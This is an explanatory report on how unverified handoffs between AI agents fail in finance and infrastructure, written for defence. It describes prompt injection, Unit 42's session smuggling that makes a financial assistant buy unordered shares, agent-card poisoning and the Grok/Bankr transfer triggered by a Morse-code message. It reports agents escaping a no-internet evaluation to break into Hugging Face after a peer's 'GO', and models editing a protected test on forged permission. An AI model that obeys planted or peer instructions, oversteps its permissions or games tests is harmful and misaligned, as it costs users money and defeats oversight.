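# AI agents in finance, operations and infrastructure: the risk of unchecked task handoffs

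## What a task handoff is, and what makes a bad one costly

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through other software. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. While a chatbot stops after producing an answer, an agent runs in a loop in which it plans a step towards the goal, takes the step with the tools it has, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent.

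A task handoff happens when one agent, program or person passes a task, result or instruction to another that will act on it. Most handoffs go right, but some go wrong because the receiver acts without checking who sent the task, whether the sender is allowed to assign it, or whether its content is correct and up to date. Any error in such an unverified handoff carries into the next step as if it were correct.

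### One task, five handoffs

Suppose a bookkeeper types an instruction to pay the invoice that arrived this morning from the company's printing firm. The request goes to an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task into parts. The orchestrator gives the first part to a sub-agent that reads documents, which opens the invoice and returns an amount, £4,200, and a bank account number. The orchestrator sends both to a second sub-agent, which has access to the company's bank account. The second sub-agent makes a tool call, a request for other software to do something, and the bank's software sends the money.

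That makes five handoffs before the payment leaves, and the bookkeeper took part in one of them. The model inside the paying sub-agent produces text that names a tool, an amount and an account. The software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into a real request to the bank. A company that wants a person to approve payments can have the harness wait for approval before it sends the request.

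Chains this long are still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and reported that by mid-2026 few organisations had deliberately built systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding tools, in which an orchestrator commonly starts several worker agents in parallel. In customer service, a routing agent typically made a single handoff to a specialist agent and attached the customer's whole query, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms and include no percentages.

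### Four things a receiver can check

The first check is whether the message came from the sender it names. Agents prove who they are to other software with secret keys or tokens. Anyone who steals a key can pass as its owner, and when several agents share one key, the receiver cannot tell them apart.

Authority is a separate matter, because a genuine sender may give an order it has no right to give. A commentary in SC Media, a trade outlet for security specialists, describes a man in Melbourne who asked his personal agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a place was its holder. It cancelled the place of the member ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and it could not undo the cancellation. The gym had, or at least meant to have, a rule about whose bookings a member could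 cancel, but its software did not enforce it.

The content of a handoff can be wrong even when the sender is genuine and authorised to send it. For example, the document-reading sub-agent could report £4,200 to the orchestrator as £42,000.

Finally, currency is whether the content is still true when the recipient acts on it. The printer may have changed banks last week, or the bookkeeper may have cancelled the order an hour ago. Permissions also go out of date. A system that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up will keep honouring one that an administrator has since withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five partner agencies, describes how an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow" decision.

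Passing one of these checks says almost nothing about the others. A perfect signature can sit on a wrong number.

Prompt injection is one of three computer security terms that describe how handoffs fail under attack. It is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, so a phishing email can contain a line that leads an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware.

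A highly privileged program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to that agent. The attacker uses the tool to send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent approves payments that the attacker could not have approved. The approvals appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work, which delays discovery.

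A trust boundary separates the components one party controls from those it must check. The printer's invoice crosses one when it enters the bookkeeper's company. A less obvious boundary lies inside the company, between the document-reading sub-agent and the orchestrator. The sub-agent belongs to the company, but everything it returns derives from a stranger's document, so the orchestrator has good reason to treat the result as if it came from outside.

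### The claim about finance, operations and infrastructure

In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, Kolhe (2026) argues that unchecked delegation becomes more dangerous as agents reach deeper into finance, operations and infrastructure. He continues, "Every unverified task handoff becomes a breach in motion." The article appeared on the website of Okta, which sells identity software (products that establish who a user or program is and what it may do). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, republished it in March 2026.

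Kolhe has a commercial interest in the claim. His biography says he is building Okta's business in security for AI agents, and it puts the opportunity at more than $100 million. The version on Okta's site recommends Okta and Auth0 products for the problems it describes, while the republished version leaves that part out. This is a reason to check the evidence for his claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

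The claim that a bad handoff is more dangerous in some settings rests on four security findings. In one, a financial agent buys shares that nobody ordered. The other three concern workplace software and coding tools. None involves a power grid, a water plant or any other physical system, which the article leaves to the next instalment of its series. Kolhe also never compares the same fault in two settings, which would be needed to support the claim.

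The word "every" is also too strong. An unverified handoff creates a risk, but most of the time the content will be right and no harm will follow. "Breach in motion" is more useful if limited to a failure that is still spreading from step to step and that nobody has yet noticed or stopped. Identity software can check identity and authority, but it can't detect that £42,000 should have been £4,200.

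### Five properties that set the cost

The sector in which an error happens is a rough guide to its cost. Five properties of the setting give a better one:

- how fast the action takes effect
- whether anyone can reverse it
- how much the agent's permissions let it touch
- how many others depend on the service
- how long an error lasts before someone detects it

The table compares three mistakes on each. A switching command is an instruction to open or close a circuit breaker, the device that connects or disconnects part of an electricity network.

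| | Wrong meeting summary | Wrong payment | Wrong switching command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | No effect until someone reads it | Seconds on an instant-payment system, longer on others | A fraction of a second once the breaker receives it |
| Reversibility | A corrected version replaces it | The payer usually needs the other bank, and often the recipient, to cooperate | Operators can often switch back, but the outage has already happened |
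| Reach of permissions | One folder, or a whole mail system if the set-up was careless | Every account the agent can draw on | Every device the control system can operate |
| Dependence of others | The people who missed the meeting | The payer, the payee and those waiting on either | Everyone supplied through that part of the network |
| Time to detection | Days, or never | Until someone reconciles the accounts or the supplier complains | Seconds if the lights go out, much longer if only a spare route is lost |

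The first four rows support the claim about finance and infrastructure, since a wrong payment or switching command is generally worse on those measures than a wrong summary. Detection does not fit this pattern, because a blackout is obvious at once, while a false sentence in a set of minutes can go unnoticed for months and shape decisions in the meantime. Switching errors are especially dangerous when they are hard to notice, such as one that removes a backup line and has no visible effect until the main line fails.

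"Operations" is too broad to be a useful category, since it covers both writing up a meeting and deleting a customer database. The gym booking was irreversible, though it belongs to neither finance nor infrastructure. Permissions also vary widely within one kind of job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. These properties depend on the action and the permissions behind it. Kolhe's claim is defensible if it means that finance and infrastructure have more actions that score badly on these properties.

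In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, chief data officer at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, attributes the new risks from agentic AI primarily to "the ability for something to be done at pace". Speed does harm mainly when errors are detected slowly. An agent that repeats a wrong payment once a minute can send 1,440 of them before anyone looks if the company reconciles its accounts once a day. Comparing payments with invoices every hour would reduce that to 60 without any change to the agent.

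### How small errors add up

If each of the five handoffs introduces an undetected error in 1% of cases, the chance that a task gets through all five without one is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. About 4.9% of tasks, or 49 in every 1,000, therefore end in a faulty result. In general, with *n* handoffs and an undetected error rate *p* at each, the faulty share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a check at each handoff catches 90% of the errors, the rate of undetected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per handoff, and the share of faulty tasks falls to about 0.5%, or 5 in 1,000.

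The 1% figure is assumed for the calculation, which also assumes that errors at different handoffs are unrelated, that one error spoils the whole result, and that no later step repairs it. Real chains do sometimes repair errors, as when a bank rejects an account number with a missing digit. They can also do worse than the formula predicts, because a sub-agent that starts from a false figure may make further mistakes.

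The assumption most likely to fail is that the check catches 90% of errors. It will catch fewer if the checker misses the same things as the sender, which is likely when both are copies of one model. Reid and colleagues point out that when a company runs many agents from a single specification, one flaw can recur identically in all of them, which has no real equivalent among employees who think independently. Suppose half of all errors are of a kind that both sender and checker miss. The check then catches 90% of the other half, or 45% of the total, and the undetected rate at each handoff is 0.55%. This leaves 27 faulty tasks in 1,000, compared with 5 when the check was independent.

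| Check at each handoff | Undetected errors per handoff | Faulty tasks per 1,000, five handoffs | Faulty tasks per 1,000, twenty handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 49 | 182 |
| Catches 90%, no shared blind spot | 0.1% | 5 | 20 |
| Catches 90%, except for the fifth of errors both miss | 0.28% | 14 | 55 |
| Catches 90%, except for the half of errors both miss | 0.55% | 27 | 104 |

Using a different model as the checker helps only with flaws in the first model. If both models read the same forged invoice, both will report the forger's account number. The checker could catch the forgery with a second source of information, such as the bank details the company recorded when it first hired the printer.

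Calculations like these describe accidental errors but are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker does not produce errors at random. An attacker who finds the one message in ten that passes the check can send it repeatedly.

### How far agents act, and how far they only advise

Bad handoffs matter in practice only to the extent that agents act. An agent that advises gives its result to a person, who decides what to do and does it, while an agent that acts makes the tool call itself. Surveys often count both kinds together, which makes their headline figures look more alarming, or more impressive, than the detailed results.

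The best data are on finance and come from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of its 196 respondents, 105 answered the full questionnaire. According to a legal briefing, The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and executed. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), another briefing, adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The results are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part, so they can't be generalised to the whole British sector.

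Other surveys also show financial firms adopting agents, but are less clear about what actions those agents take. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 352 financial firms worldwide that responded between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were adopting agents, including 29% that were running pilots and 23% that had gone further. Four of the five most common uses of AI of any kind were back-office work. Participation was voluntary, and the Cambridge researchers caution that firms more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用* reports that 30% used agents in their business and another 25% were piloting them. They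 used agents mainly to find data, draft text, write software and run workflows, and also for some activities related to trading.

CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, which republished Kolhe's article, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. Much of the gap between that 93% and the British survey's 2% probably reflects different definitions of autonomy. An agent that files a support ticket without asking anyone has some autonomy, but not the broad autonomy that the British figure counts.

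The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. But the FCA has noted that agents can already manage payments and investments and transact with other agents, as The Paypers reports in *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The Legal 500 mentions several pilots of agent-led payments among applications to the FCA's testing programmes.

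An advising agent is safer only while the person who receives its advice checks it. The Cambridge researchers warn that the volume and speed of AI-written code make manual review increasingly ineffective. Among the British respondents, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms for their most important outside systems, and only 24% claimed deep technical understanding of third-party systems. Many firms also depend on the same few suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships in the survey.

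The evidence is thinner for company operations. Reid and colleagues found that the agents in use inside organisations were mostly coding assistants, research agents and personal assistants, used where a person can review the output or a program can test it. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits. Agents act most often in coding, and code that passes review can change a live service. Operations and IT made up about 31% of reported AI deployments in British finance, though this figure covers every kind of AI, not just agents.

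Infrastructure has the least data of the three fields. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned American electricity utilities in April 2026. The trade magazine T&D World reports in *Deloitte* that 38% of the utilities, or about 23, were piloting or deploying agents. The article doesn't separate agents that advise from agents that act. The most mature uses of AI in the survey were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. The first three mostly involve telling people where to look.

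Utilities have been slow to automate switching, even with conventional systems. Only 12% of North American utilities had fully deployed systems that locate a fault, isolate it and restore supply automatically, according to a survey for an equipment maker summarised in T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'*. That suggests few agents are operating breakers today, although the survey did not measure this directly. Record-keeping may be the more immediate weakness. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility might see the effect of a wrong command within seconds but take weeks to find the handoff that caused it.

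## A research agent that made a financial assistant buy shares

The financial example in Kolhe's article comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In October 2025 the team showed how one AI agent could get another to buy shares that the user had never ordered. They called the technique agent session smuggling. The Japanese edition of the write-up, *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), is dated 31 October.

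Unit 42 built both agents. The financial assistant talked to the user, could look up the user's portfolio and had a tool for buying shares. The research assistant supplied market news. Unit 42 made it malicious and ran it as a separate service to represent another company's agent. The financial assistant passed the user's request for news to the research assistant.

### A protocol that lets the other side ask questions

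The agents communicated through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a shared set of rules that lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025 and two months later transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that oversees open software projects. More than 50 technology companies endorsed it within months.

An exchange starts when the client agent, which has a task to hand over, downloads the remote agent's card. The card is a file in which the publisher lists the remote agent's name, skills, web address and login method. The client logs in and sends its request. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task that can run for a long time. During the task, the remote agent may pause to ask the client for more information or a fresh login, and the work resumes when the client replies. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues,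 2026), a security analysis of version 1.0.0 of the protocol, reports that these pauses can repeat without limit.

Honest agents need the pause to ask for missing details. An agent that books travel, for example, may have to ask whether the customer can leave on Thursday. But the pause also lets the remote agent, which accepted the task, send requests to the client agent that assigned it. A2A deliberately hides each agent's reasoning and tools from the others, so the client has little besides the wording of a question to judge whether the remote agent needs the answer.

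### What passed between the agents

In the first test, the user asked for their portfolio and profile, and then for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant forwarded the briefing request to the research assistant, which asked a series of clarifying questions before answering. Each question seemed harmless, but the financial assistant's replies gradually revealed the user's earlier conversation, the standing instructions from its developer, the list of its tools and the format each tool expects. The financial assistant's log contains 17 entries between the request and the briefing, all of them part of this exchange.

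The second test assumed that the attacker already knew the assistant's tools, either from public information or from an attack like the first. The user again asked for news. This time the research assistant replied with extra requirements, presented as part of processing the request. The financial assistant took four further steps before the briefing arrived, during which it bought 10 shares.

The research assistant delivered the news summary. Unit 42 could also see the other steps, including the share purchase, because it used a developer's screen that displays every internal step. It says a user in an ordinary chat window would probably have seen only the summary. The user would then learn of the purchase when they next checked their portfolio, and could sell the shares at whatever the market price was by then.

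### Which check was missing

The research assistant had no access to the user's account, so it got the financial assistant, which did have access, to buy the shares. This makes the financial assistant a confused deputy.

The research assistant's job was to answer a question about the news, which gave it no authority to order a trade, but nobody had checked this. The financial assistant was allowed to use the buying tool, but nothing required the user to have requested the purchase. A rule in the harness could have refused any purchase that the user had not asked for. It would have stopped the trade however persuasive the messages were, because the model would not have made the decision. The first test also lacked a check on authority, where the research assistant had no right to the user's earlier conversation.

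The order for 10 shares was wrong only because the user didn't want it, and the only way to discover that was to check what the user had asked for. Checking the sender would have made no difference, because the messages came from the agent that the financial assistant had contacted. Nothing was out of date, and the order had no misplaced digit.

### What a signature proves

Unit 42 nevertheless recommends signed agent cards. The publisher signs the card with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. An impostor with a similar name can't produce that signature. Signatures also help investigators establish which agent took part.

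Verified credentials don't help when the real partner is compromised or dishonest. If an attacker takes over the research company's agent, or the agent reads a planted instruction in a web page, its card is still valid and its login still works. If the company itself turns dishonest, it can sign whatever it likes. Unit 42 concedes that verified credentials do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent.

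The skills listed on a card are a separate problem, because the publisher writes them in. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the signature confirms who published the card, but not whether the agent has those skills. An agent could advertise skills it lacks, collect the confidential data sent with each task and return invented results without breaking the protocol's rules.

Identity also gets lost along a chain of agents. Suppose a user gives a task to agent A, which passes part of it to agent B, which passes part of that to agent C. A2A establishes identity one connection at a time, so C can identify B but not the user who started the task. When C needs a login for an outside service, its request travels back to the user through B and A, and appears to come from A. The user must decide whether to approve it without knowing which agent needs the login. If B is malicious, it can keep the login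 and use it again.

Signed payment permissions leave a similar gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates that are supposed to secure purchases by agents. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested the protocol and used planted text to manipulate how a shopping agent ranked products and to extract sensitive data about its user. A genuine mandate can still authorize payment for a product that planted text moved to the top of the list.

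### Comparing each request with the original task

Context grounding, another of Unit 42's proposals, deals more directly with what went wrong. When the session opens, the client agent records the purpose of the user's request as a "task anchor". It then compares the meaning of each instruction from the remote agent with that anchor. If an instruction strays too far, the client flags a possible hijacking and ends the session.

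This should catch a research agent that suddenly asks for files to be deleted. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which covers attacks through planted text, distinguishes between a complete switch to an unrelated task, a partial deviation, and extra actions alongside the user's task. A complete switch is the easiest to spot. The share purchase in Unit 42's example was an extra action, and the news summary still arrived, so a check of the final answer alone would have found nothing wrong.

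A check on each instruction is more likely to work, but much depends on the threshold. An instruction to buy shares in an AI company is close in subject to a request for news about AI companies. A strict threshold would catch it but would also end some legitimate sessions. The first test is even harder, because asking which shares the user owns fits the task of preparing a useful briefing, yet answering would leak the portfolio.

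Context grounding can't catch a lie that stays on topic. The research assistant could have invented a takeover in its briefing, and the user might have bought the shares without any hidden instruction. If the user had instead asked the assistant to find a promising AI company and buy 10 of its shares, a malicious recommendation would have matched the anchor exactly. Catching it would require a second source of information about the company.

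Unit 42 reports no test of context grounding, so it gives no figures for how many attacks the technique catches or how many legitimate sessions it interrupts. It considers the most effective measure to be requiring a person to approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. It also suggests showing users what their agent is doing as it works, which would have made the purchase visible, but only to a user who was watching.

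### How far the demonstration goes

Unit 42 showed that the attack is possible but gave no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably it works. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI agents, and the write-up recommends several of its products. At publication, Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique outside a test, and it considered the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, a setup many companies would start with.

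The team stressed that it had found no vulnerability in A2A itself. It argued that any protocol that keeps the context of a conversation would allow the same attack if the agents trusted each other. Lotfi and colleagues consider the protocol itself unsound, though their argument concerns other attacks. They used language models to turn the written specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for harmful sequences that no rule forbids. The search produced 16 candidates, and 11 remained after manual review removed one duplicate and four that existing rules would have prevented.

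In one of the 11, a client that knows the identifier of someone else's conversation can start a new task inside it. The remote agent then uses everything the other client has said to answer the intruder, and the intruder's messages influence the other client's later results. A2A ties each task to its creator but has no such rule for conversations. Unlike Unit 42's attack, this one comes from a malicious client. Lotfi and colleagues reported this problem and the loss of identity along a chain to the protocol's maintainers, and are working with them on both.

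They assumed that every party follows all the rules and turns on every optional safeguard, so better configuration would not remove these gaps. But they worked from the specification and did not attack running systems. A particular product may well have an ownership check that the specification does not require.

An attack can also start before the conversation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a test in which the instruction is in the agent card. If the client's software puts the card directly into the model's context, the model can treat a line in the description as an order, and the attacker may get the user's data. Signing the card wouldn't prevent this if the publisher wrote the line.

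The most serious later case had no outside attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents were supposed to have no internet access. The agents got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts one exchange from the published reasoning records. An agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent's next reasoning included the line "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!", and it ran the unauthorised code.

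This was an unverified handoff on real systems, and again nothing checked the agents' authority. Neither the first agent nor the second had the right to approve the attack.

### Do agents obey other agents more readily?

Unit 42 says that agents are often designed to trust the agents they work with. It links to an experiment by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, who tried to get agents to install malware that gave an attacker control of the computer. The agents had access to a terminal, a tool that runs commands on the machine. The malicious command reached them by three routes:

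- directly, in the text of the prompt
- through a document, as hidden white text on a white background, which the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question
- through another agent, which read the poisoned document, had no terminal of its own and passed the command to an agent that did

The revised paper covers 18 models, in versions from November 2024 to July 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI companies have since replaced them with several newer generations, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers tried each of six prompts up to three times on every model and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. An earlier version of the paper covered 17 models and gave quite different figures.

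| Route of the command | Vulnerable models, earlier version | Vulnerable models, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The earlier figures suggest a wide gap between a direct instruction and one from another agent. In the revised figures, only one model, Llama 4, accounts for the gap. Part of the change probably comes from the counting rule, which treats a model that complied once the same as one that complied every time. The success rate of the best single prompt is a fairer comparison, and it still differs, at 77.8% through a document and 100% through another agent.

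It is less clear whether that difference comes from trust between agents. The direct and document prompts surrounded the command with urgent demands to run it or to ignore what the model knew, and the models that refused did so because they recognised malicious intent. The second agent received only the bare command, and its only job was to carry out instructions from other agents. A fair test of trust would have a human user send the same bare command to the same agent, which none of the three routes did. The 100% result may therefore reflect the agent's assigned role at least as much as its trust in another agent.

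The distinction may matter little in practice, because real systems often assign the same job. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes hierarchies in which sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independent verification. Roles can also weaken refusals. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents cast as lower in status in simulated conversations complied more often with unsafe requests.

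A further test by Lupinacci and colleagues suggests that the tool was the bigger factor. They retested three of the models with a tool meant only for testing network connections in place of the terminal. The direct and document routes still worked, because the models passed the tool a second command added to the network address. The route through another agent failed on all three models, because the receiving agent kept only the address, which was all it needed. When the researchers switched to a file-search tool that can also launch other programs, the attack through another agent succeeded again on all three.

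Robinson and colleagues tested whether six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, would follow bad advice from another AI. The 24 tasks involved finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best offer from a set that included a scam, and selecting the code change that actually fixed a flaw. Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Malicious advice lowered this by 40.6 percentage points, to about 31%. Honest advice raised it to 91%, so an agent that ignored all advice from its peers would miss out on that improvement.

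The models could often recognise bad advice when asked, but they did not reliably use this ability. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each suggested action from −1 to 1 before acting. Every model's average rating was below zero for malicious suggestions and above zero for honest ones.

Advice is still weaker than an order or a grant of permission. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested a forged permission on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model had to repair software without changing a protected test file, and no correct repair could pass the test. In some runs the model learned that another agent had changed the file. In others it received a message falsely claiming that someone in charge had approved the change.

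The other agent's example led to no forbidden edits in 104 runs. The forged permission led to three in 52 runs, two by Sol and one by Gemini, which undid its edit on the next turn. Sol made both of its edits when it had a full set of programming tools, and made none in seven runs when it had to write each change as a formal patch. These are small numbers from a single-author preprint, and some conditions had only two runs. They suggest that current models treat a claim of permission differently from another agent's example, and an attacker can choose to forge permission.

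## Grok and Bankr: a chatbot's public reply that moved money

On 4 May 2026, someone used two AI systems to take cryptocurrency worth about $174,000 from a wallet he had no access to. He reportedly asked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to decode a message. Grok's public reply contained a payment order, and Bankr, a service that makes cryptocurrency transactions on request, carried it out. This happened on a live system with real money, unlike the share purchase in Unit 42's session-smuggling test.

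### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

People use Bankr by tagging @bankrbot in a post on X and asking in plain English to buy, swap or send tokens. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. A transfer is valid if the wallet's secret key has signed it, but users never handle that key. *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), by Privy, the company that supplied the wallets, explains that servers manage each wallet on the user's behalf and that Bankr can make transactions from it.

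Grok's wallet dates from early 2025, when a user asked Grok about tokens on Base, a blockchain network (a public transaction ledger shared by many computers). Grok's reply triggered Bankr to create the wallet and launch a new token, DebtReliefBot or DRB, which was supposed to raise money towards the US national debt. According to Privy, DRB had 96,000 traders in under two weeks. So Bankr had been acting on Grok's public replies from the start, and Privy presented this as a success at the time.

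Bankr says that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr holds no keys. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, also said nobody at xAI administered the wallet. According to Base's documentation, Bankr stores and manages keys, but that documentation describes a wallet service for agents built with a program called OpenClaw, and the service may work differently from Grok's wallet. In either case, Bankr could send Grok's tokens without anyone at xAI taking part.

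### What happened on 4 May

The attacker's post no longer exists, so the evidence for each step varies.

| Step | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Membership token | The attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership, which widened its transfer rights | News reports, which disagree on how the token got there |
| Encoded post | The attacker asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code | News reports and Grok's own later account |
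| Grok's reply | Grok posted the decoded order and tagged @bankrbot | News reports; Bankr confirms that Grok issued a transfer instruction |
| Transfer | Bankr sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address | The public ledger and Bankr's own post |
| Sale | The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them | News reports, citing an X user |

The transfer is the best-documented part of the incident. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives its identifier and block number, 45543997, so anyone can look it up on the ledger. The ledger records the amount and the two addresses, but not why Bankr sent the tokens.

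The role of the membership token is less certain. It was an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token that one wallet can send to another. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the attacker found it in Grok's wallet, while BeInCrypto and John say he sent it there as a gift. *Indirect prompt injection*, by the security auditor Zealynx, says the token changed the wallet from read-only to able to transfer and swap. If that is right, Bankr let strangers change the permissions of a wallet they didn't own. But in the statement BeInCrypto quotes, Bankr blames a prompt injection and doesn't mention the token, and CryptoSlate treats the token as only part of the explanation.

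Nobody has recovered the exact wording of the post. Zealynx quotes a decoded order to send the tokens "to my wallet" but gives no source. In a post from Grok's account, "my wallet" would naturally mean Grok's own wallet, so either the quotation is incomplete or Bankr took "my" to refer to the attacker. A report carried by the crypto exchange MEXC says Grok later confirmed receiving Morse code that named a particular address. This is weak evidence because a chatbot asked about a famous incident may repeat what others have written about it.

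### Why Bankr obeyed

Bankr let an X account spend from its wallet by posting an order. This is reasonable for most accounts, because only the owner can log in and post. But Grok's account replies to strangers in public, and a stranger can often choose the words of its reply by asking for a translation. Anyone on X therefore had a way to make Grok's account post an order to send tokens from its wallet.

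The order passed an identity check because it came from Grok's account. Under Bankr's rule, it also passed a check on authority because that account owned the wallet. Bankr didn't check who had originated the instruction, although that information was in the post Grok was replying to.

Zealynx calls this a confused-deputy problem, with Bankr as the deputy. The term also fits Grok, because the attacker used the spending authority of Grok's account, which the attacker did not have. Grok did nothing unusual when it translated text at a user's request. The translation became dangerous only because another program was checking Grok's replies for instructions.

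xAI could have reduced the risk on its side. CryptoSlate suggests screening decoded text before Grok posts it, and removing anything that looks like a command to another program. However, xAI would have to anticipate every bot on X that might act on a post, and every code in which someone might hide an order. Bankr only had to check its own payments.

### The check that a rewrite lost

According to Bankr's founder, an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass planted instructions to another. Bankr then rewrote the agent, and the new version lacked this block.

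Zealynx says, again without a source, that Bankr deliberately removed the block before launch. CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto report the founder's account of a rewrite, which does not make clear whether the developers dropped the block on purpose or forgot it.

The block would have been easy to forget. After a rewrite, developers mostly test whether the product still does what it used to do, and a payment bot without the block still buys, swaps and sends correctly. The omission shows up only when someone sends an order that the old version would have refused. A developer who sees a line that ignores one named account may also mistake it for leftover code, unless a comment explains the attack it prevents. Developers can guard against both mistakes with an automatic test that submits a transfer order from Grok's account and fails unless the software refuses it, which would have caught the missing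 block in Bankr's new version before release.

Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok, but this protects only one wallet. Another chatbot that has a Bankr wallet and answers strangers on X would have the same weakness, unless Bankr blocks it too or its owner uses a setting that stops Bankr from acting on X replies.

### Getting the money back

Reports value the 3 billion tokens at between $150,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto and John put them at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives a value of about $200,000. The attacker may have received less, because selling so many tokens at once tends to push the price down.

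The right key had signed the transfer, so the network had no reason to reject it. Once the transfer was on the ledger, neither Bankr nor xAI could cancel it, and there was no receiving bank that could freeze or return the payment. The money could come back only if the recipient chose to return it. An exchange can sometimes freeze stolen funds that reach it, but this attacker reportedly sold the tokens almost immediately.

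The attacker returned most of the money. Bankr's founder put the share at 80% and said that the DRB community would discuss the rest. That remainder comes to between $30,000 and $40,000, and some reports describe it as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group that speaks for holders of the token, called the whole episode theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

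If the Task Force is right, the money was recovered only because the attacker failed to stay anonymous, and a more careful thief could have kept everything. The order and the transfer were both public, and people noticed them quickly, but the transfer had already gone through, so fast detection made little difference.

### Which controls would have stopped the transfer

Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, a help page from August 2026, lists the controls Bankr now offers for every wallet. By default, a wallet can send at most $500 in one transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Owners can also pause all transactions or restrict transfers to a list of permitted recipients, a restriction that is off by default.

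A limit of $500 a day would have rejected the DRB transfer, which was 300 to 400 times that amount, so no such limit was in force on Grok's wallet on 4 May. The feature may not have existed yet. Bankr's *Safety & Access Control*, a guide from April 2026, describes settings for API keys, the secret codes that let other programs use the service. Those settings would probably not have protected Grok's wallet, because the attacker's order arrived in a public post. Bankr added the section on wallet limits in a revision published by 14 May.

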